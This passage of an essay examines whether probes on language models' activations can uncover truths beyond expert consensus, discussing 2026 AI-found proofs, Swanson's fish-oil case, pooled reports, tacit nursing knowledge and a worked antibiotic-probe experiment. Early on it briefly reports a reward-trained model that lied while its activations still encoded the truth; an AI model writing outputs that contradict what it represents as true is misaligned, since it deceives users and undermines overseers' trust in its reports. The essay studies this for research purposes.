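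It also works only where someone can check the answers. A computer can verify a proof in minutes, but a trial of a new drug takes years. If people judge the answers instead, the model learns to produce what they accept and is rewarded for repeating misconceptions they share.

Even good checks act on what the model writes, not directly on its activations. A model that has learned to write correct proofs may therefore keep the same truth direction for medical claims. When Jayabahu's reward-trained model lied, its activations still encoded the truth, so a model's output can differ from what its activations encode. To find out whether training with such checks moves a truth direction towards the facts, researchers could fit a probe before and after the training and compare the two probes on claims that experts got wrong.

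### Proofs that were not in the corpus

Mathematical results from late 2026 leave little doubt that systems built on text can go beyond their corpus. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

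determinant: ad − bc; permanent: ad + bc.

Larger tables have more terms, but the determinant and the permanent still differ only in that some terms of the determinant have a minus sign. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables. Valiant conjectured that no method using additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent.

*VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations for an n × n table must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, even n¹⁰⁰. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) gives a slightly weaker bound for OpenAI's proof, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

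Experts already expected VP ≠ VNP to be true, so these proofs went beyond the corpus without contradicting it. An October result did contradict it. The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a long list of simple conditions. It states that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, in which the exponent grows roughly like

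n · log log n / √(log n).

This divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this eventually falls below cn for any c. Anthropic's own refutation came from a separate model.

This hypothesis was part of the expert consensus. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post by Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, includes a note he wrote two years earlier in which he called it "widely believed". He used the same words for two other conjectures, that no method is substantially faster than the known ones for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, or for finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. Anthropic's AI refuted both. For the three-number problem, it reduced the running time on a list of n numbers from about n² to n^1.9992, a tiny gain but enough to disprove the conjecture. Gasarch's main evidence for all three conjectures had been that many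 people had looked for faster methods and failed. A corpus contains many records of such failures, so a model that simply tracked expert consensus would have had little basis for continuing the search.

These results don't reveal how much checked training contributed, compared with the size of the models or the length of the search.

### Was the theorem already in the activations?

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the company's model needed 14 million tokens of output, roughly the length of a hundred long books, to find the core algorithm without any human input. When a model reads the sentence "3-SAT requires exponential time", it processes the sentence once through a fixed number of layers. During the search, everything the model wrote became input for its next step, so it could build on intermediate results that did not exist at the start. Its success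 therefore does not show that the refutation was already present in the activations, where a good probe could have found it.

Someone who has learned the axioms of geometry has everything needed to derive its theorems, but we wouldn't say that they already know them all. Similarly, the parameters may have contained the skills and background needed to find the algorithm without representing the algorithm itself. The earlier probing experiments are consistent with this, since truth directions learned from simple facts carried over poorly to statements the model had to work out.

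A probe also returns only a number. If it had scored the exponential time hypothesis as false, mathematicians would have had a hint about where to look, but no algorithm to disprove it. Such a hint would still be valuable, and a model might encode one before it finds a proof, much as mathematicians have hunches. Evidence for this would have to come from activations recorded before the model began its search.

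### Joining published findings

The findings a probe could reach without a long search depend on what the training text contains. In the simplest case, two groups of researchers have each published half of an argument and nobody has combined them.

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic example in 1986. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply. Papers on the condition reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick and that their platelets tended to clump. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less thick and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups of papers rarely mentioned each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In a small controlled trial in 1989, fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had the condition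 on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease.

A model trained on papers about a treatment and papers about a condition may represent a connection between the two even if no sentence states it, and a probe could score a huge number of such pairs. But very few pairs have a real connection. Suppose 1,000 treatments and 1,000 conditions give a million pairs, of which 100 are useful. A probe that flags all 100 but also flags 1 percent of the others produces about 10,000 false positives, so only about 1 percent of the pairs it flags are useful. Such a probe would work best for ranking pairs that someone then checks by reading the papers.

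When a model combines published claims, errors that experts share carry over into its conclusions. A model trained on the medical papers of 1975 could combine the claim that stress increases stomach acid with the claim that acid causes ulcers, and give relaxation a high score as a cure. Both claims would have had respectable support at the time, so a probe that tracked expert consensus would accept them.

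Errors are less of a problem in mathematics, because a checker can reject an argument with a faulty step. The new proofs made good use of older ideas. Fortnow notes that Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof combines a variant of a theory by the mathematician Volker Strassen with diagonalization, a very old technique. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper cites works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system.

### Pooling scattered observations

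A fact may also be spread over many observations that mean little individually. If hundreds of doctors each mention one patient who became dizzy on a new drug, each may put it down to chance. The fine-tuned model that identified Paris from thousands of distances shows that training can combine evidence of this kind. A probe could estimate how common the side effect is before anyone has counted the reports.

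As with the pooled answers of many writers, shared errors remain. If n independent reports of some quantity have individual errors of typical size s, and all of them share a bias b, then the average squared error of the pooled estimate is

b² + s²/n.

Suppose that people's reports of how long a drug takes to work typically have random errors of 10 days, plus a shared bias of 3 days because everyone counts from the prescription instead of the first dose. The average of 100 reports would typically be off by √(9 + 1), or about 3.2 days. With 10,000 reports, it would still be off by about 3.0 days.

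A news story can bias many reports in the same direction. After a newspaper warns that a drug causes dizziness, more doctors ask about dizziness and more patients notice it, so the text contains many more reports of it even if the drug has no such effect. Comparing reports from before and after the story would help detect this bias, if dates can be recovered from the model or its corpus.

### Tacit expert knowledge

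Experts often make good decisions without being able to state the rule they follow. An experienced nurse may call a doctor because a patient "looks wrong", and the notes record the call but not what the nurse noticed. If the notes also contain enough details about the patients, a model that predicts the next entry has to learn some of the relationship between those details and the nurse's decision to call.

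The AlphaZero study suggests a way to extract this knowledge. Researchers could look for a direction in the model's activations that separates experienced nurses' notes from beginners' notes about similar patients, then use the cases that score highest along it to teach new nurses. They should include a control group that studies random cases, which the chess study lacked, and judge the nurses by what happened to the patients, since agreement with experienced nurses would only show that the new nurses had learned to imitate them.

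Habits and prejudices are tacit, as skill can be. If experienced staff take some patients' pain less seriously, their notes will reflect both this bias and their real skill, and so will a direction for "experienced judgement". Patient outcomes can only partly separate the two, because if nobody investigated a patient's symptoms, the records may never show the right diagnosis.

### Contradicting the consensus

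The most valuable insight would be that the experts are wrong, but truth probes are least suited to provide it. For a probe to reveal such an error, the training text has to contain evidence against the consensus, such as anomalous measurements or a minority's arguments, and the model has to give that evidence more weight than the many passages that repeat the accepted view. The experiments with implanted documents suggest that truth directions often reflect the repeated view instead.

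The refuted conjectures allow a better version of the test suggested earlier for studies that failed to replicate. Researchers could take models whose training text ends before October 2026 and fit a truth probe on settled mathematical statements. They would then check whether the probe scores the three conjectures that AI refuted lower than widely believed ones that turned out to be true, such as VP ≠ VNP. Proofs provide unusually reliable labels, and the test needs no vintage models. However, a firm result would require more conjectures, so researchers would have to add others that mathematicians settled after earlier cutoffs.

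Outside mathematics, contradicting the consensus may require new basic assumptions. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models cannot supply them. His example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it, Newton's theory of gravity fitted nearly every observation, and astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to correct. Zahavy accepts that a model could derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, and perhaps even detect the conflict between Maxwell's equations and Newton's absolute time. But he thinks choosing the right new assumptions takes a kind of physical imagination that text does not provide.

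The proofs from later in 2026 start from accepted axioms, so they do not refute this. But they weaken the general view that these systems can only rearrange what they have read, which Zahavy supports partly with older reports of models struggling with basic arithmetic. His point about evidence is stronger. If nearly all the text and data fit the accepted theory, there may be nothing for a probe to find.

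### A worked case: an unstudied compound

Suppose researchers fit a probe on statements about which compounds kill a certain bacterium, using laboratory results as labels. They apply it to compounds nobody has tested, and it scores compound K 0.9 out of 1. K contains a ring of atoms that also occurs in several successful antibiotics. The model may have combined facts about how that ring attacks bacteria. Or it may have learned that chemists like the ring, in which case the score predicts what chemists would say.

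A predictor of expert opinion helps to tell these apart. The researchers ask chemists to rate several hundred untested compounds without seeing the truth probe's scores, then fit a second probe to predict the ratings. The second probe predicts a rating of 0.85 for K. K may well work, since chemists are often right, but the researchers have learned little from the truth probe that they couldn't have learned by asking the chemists. Compound M is more interesting because its truth score is 0.8 but its predicted rating is 0.2.

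The researchers then test 200 compounds in the laboratory, 50 from each combination of high or low score and high or low rating. They pick compounds at random within each group so that chemists' preferences don't affect which ones get tested, a problem that made the predictions of new thermoelectric materials hard to interpret. For this step they use the chemists' actual ratings rather than predicted ones, because an imprecise predictor would leave some opinion in the score that could be mistaken for chemistry. The table gives two possible results.

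| Truth score | Chemists' rating | Compounds that work, if the score reflects only opinion | Compounds that work, if it also reflects chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 15 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Low | High | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| High | Low | 3 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Low | Low | 3 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

If the score reflects only opinion, compounds that chemists rate alike will work equally often whatever their score. If it also reflects chemistry, high-scoring compounds will work more often than low-scoring ones at both levels of chemists' ratings.

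Altering the training text can show what a score depends on. The researchers fine-tune three copies of the model, each on the same number of invented documents. In one set, reviewers dismiss compounds with K's ring but give no data. In another, laboratories report that the ring fails to attach to its target in the bacterium, without interpreting the result. The third set is about unrelated compounds and shows how much fine-tuning alone moves the score. If K's score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 after the dismissive reviews but only to 0.85 after the measurements, the score depends mainly on opinion. The reverse would suggest that the model draws on reported evidence. The researchers should check both the original probe and newly fitted ones, since fine-tuning can make either inaccurate.

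Even a score that depends on reported evidence could be wrong. The model responds to the invented measurements even though they are false. If every laboratory had made the same mistake with the real compounds, the score would reflect that mistake too.

Models trained on dated text provide a check that needs no invented documents. Suppose laboratories published the key measurements of the ring in 2004, but chemists became enthusiastic about it only after a review in 2015. The researchers train small models on chemistry papers up to 2003, 2010 and 2020. A small neuroscience model that beat experts on BrainBench showed that this is feasible for a single field. If K's score is already high in the 2010 model, the later enthusiasm cannot be the cause. If the score rises only in the 2020 model, opinion is more likely the cause, although the researchers would have to check that no important measurements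 appeared between 2010 and 2020.

With a limited laboratory budget, the researchers should start with compounds like M if their scores are already high in the 2010 model and stay high despite the dismissive reviews.
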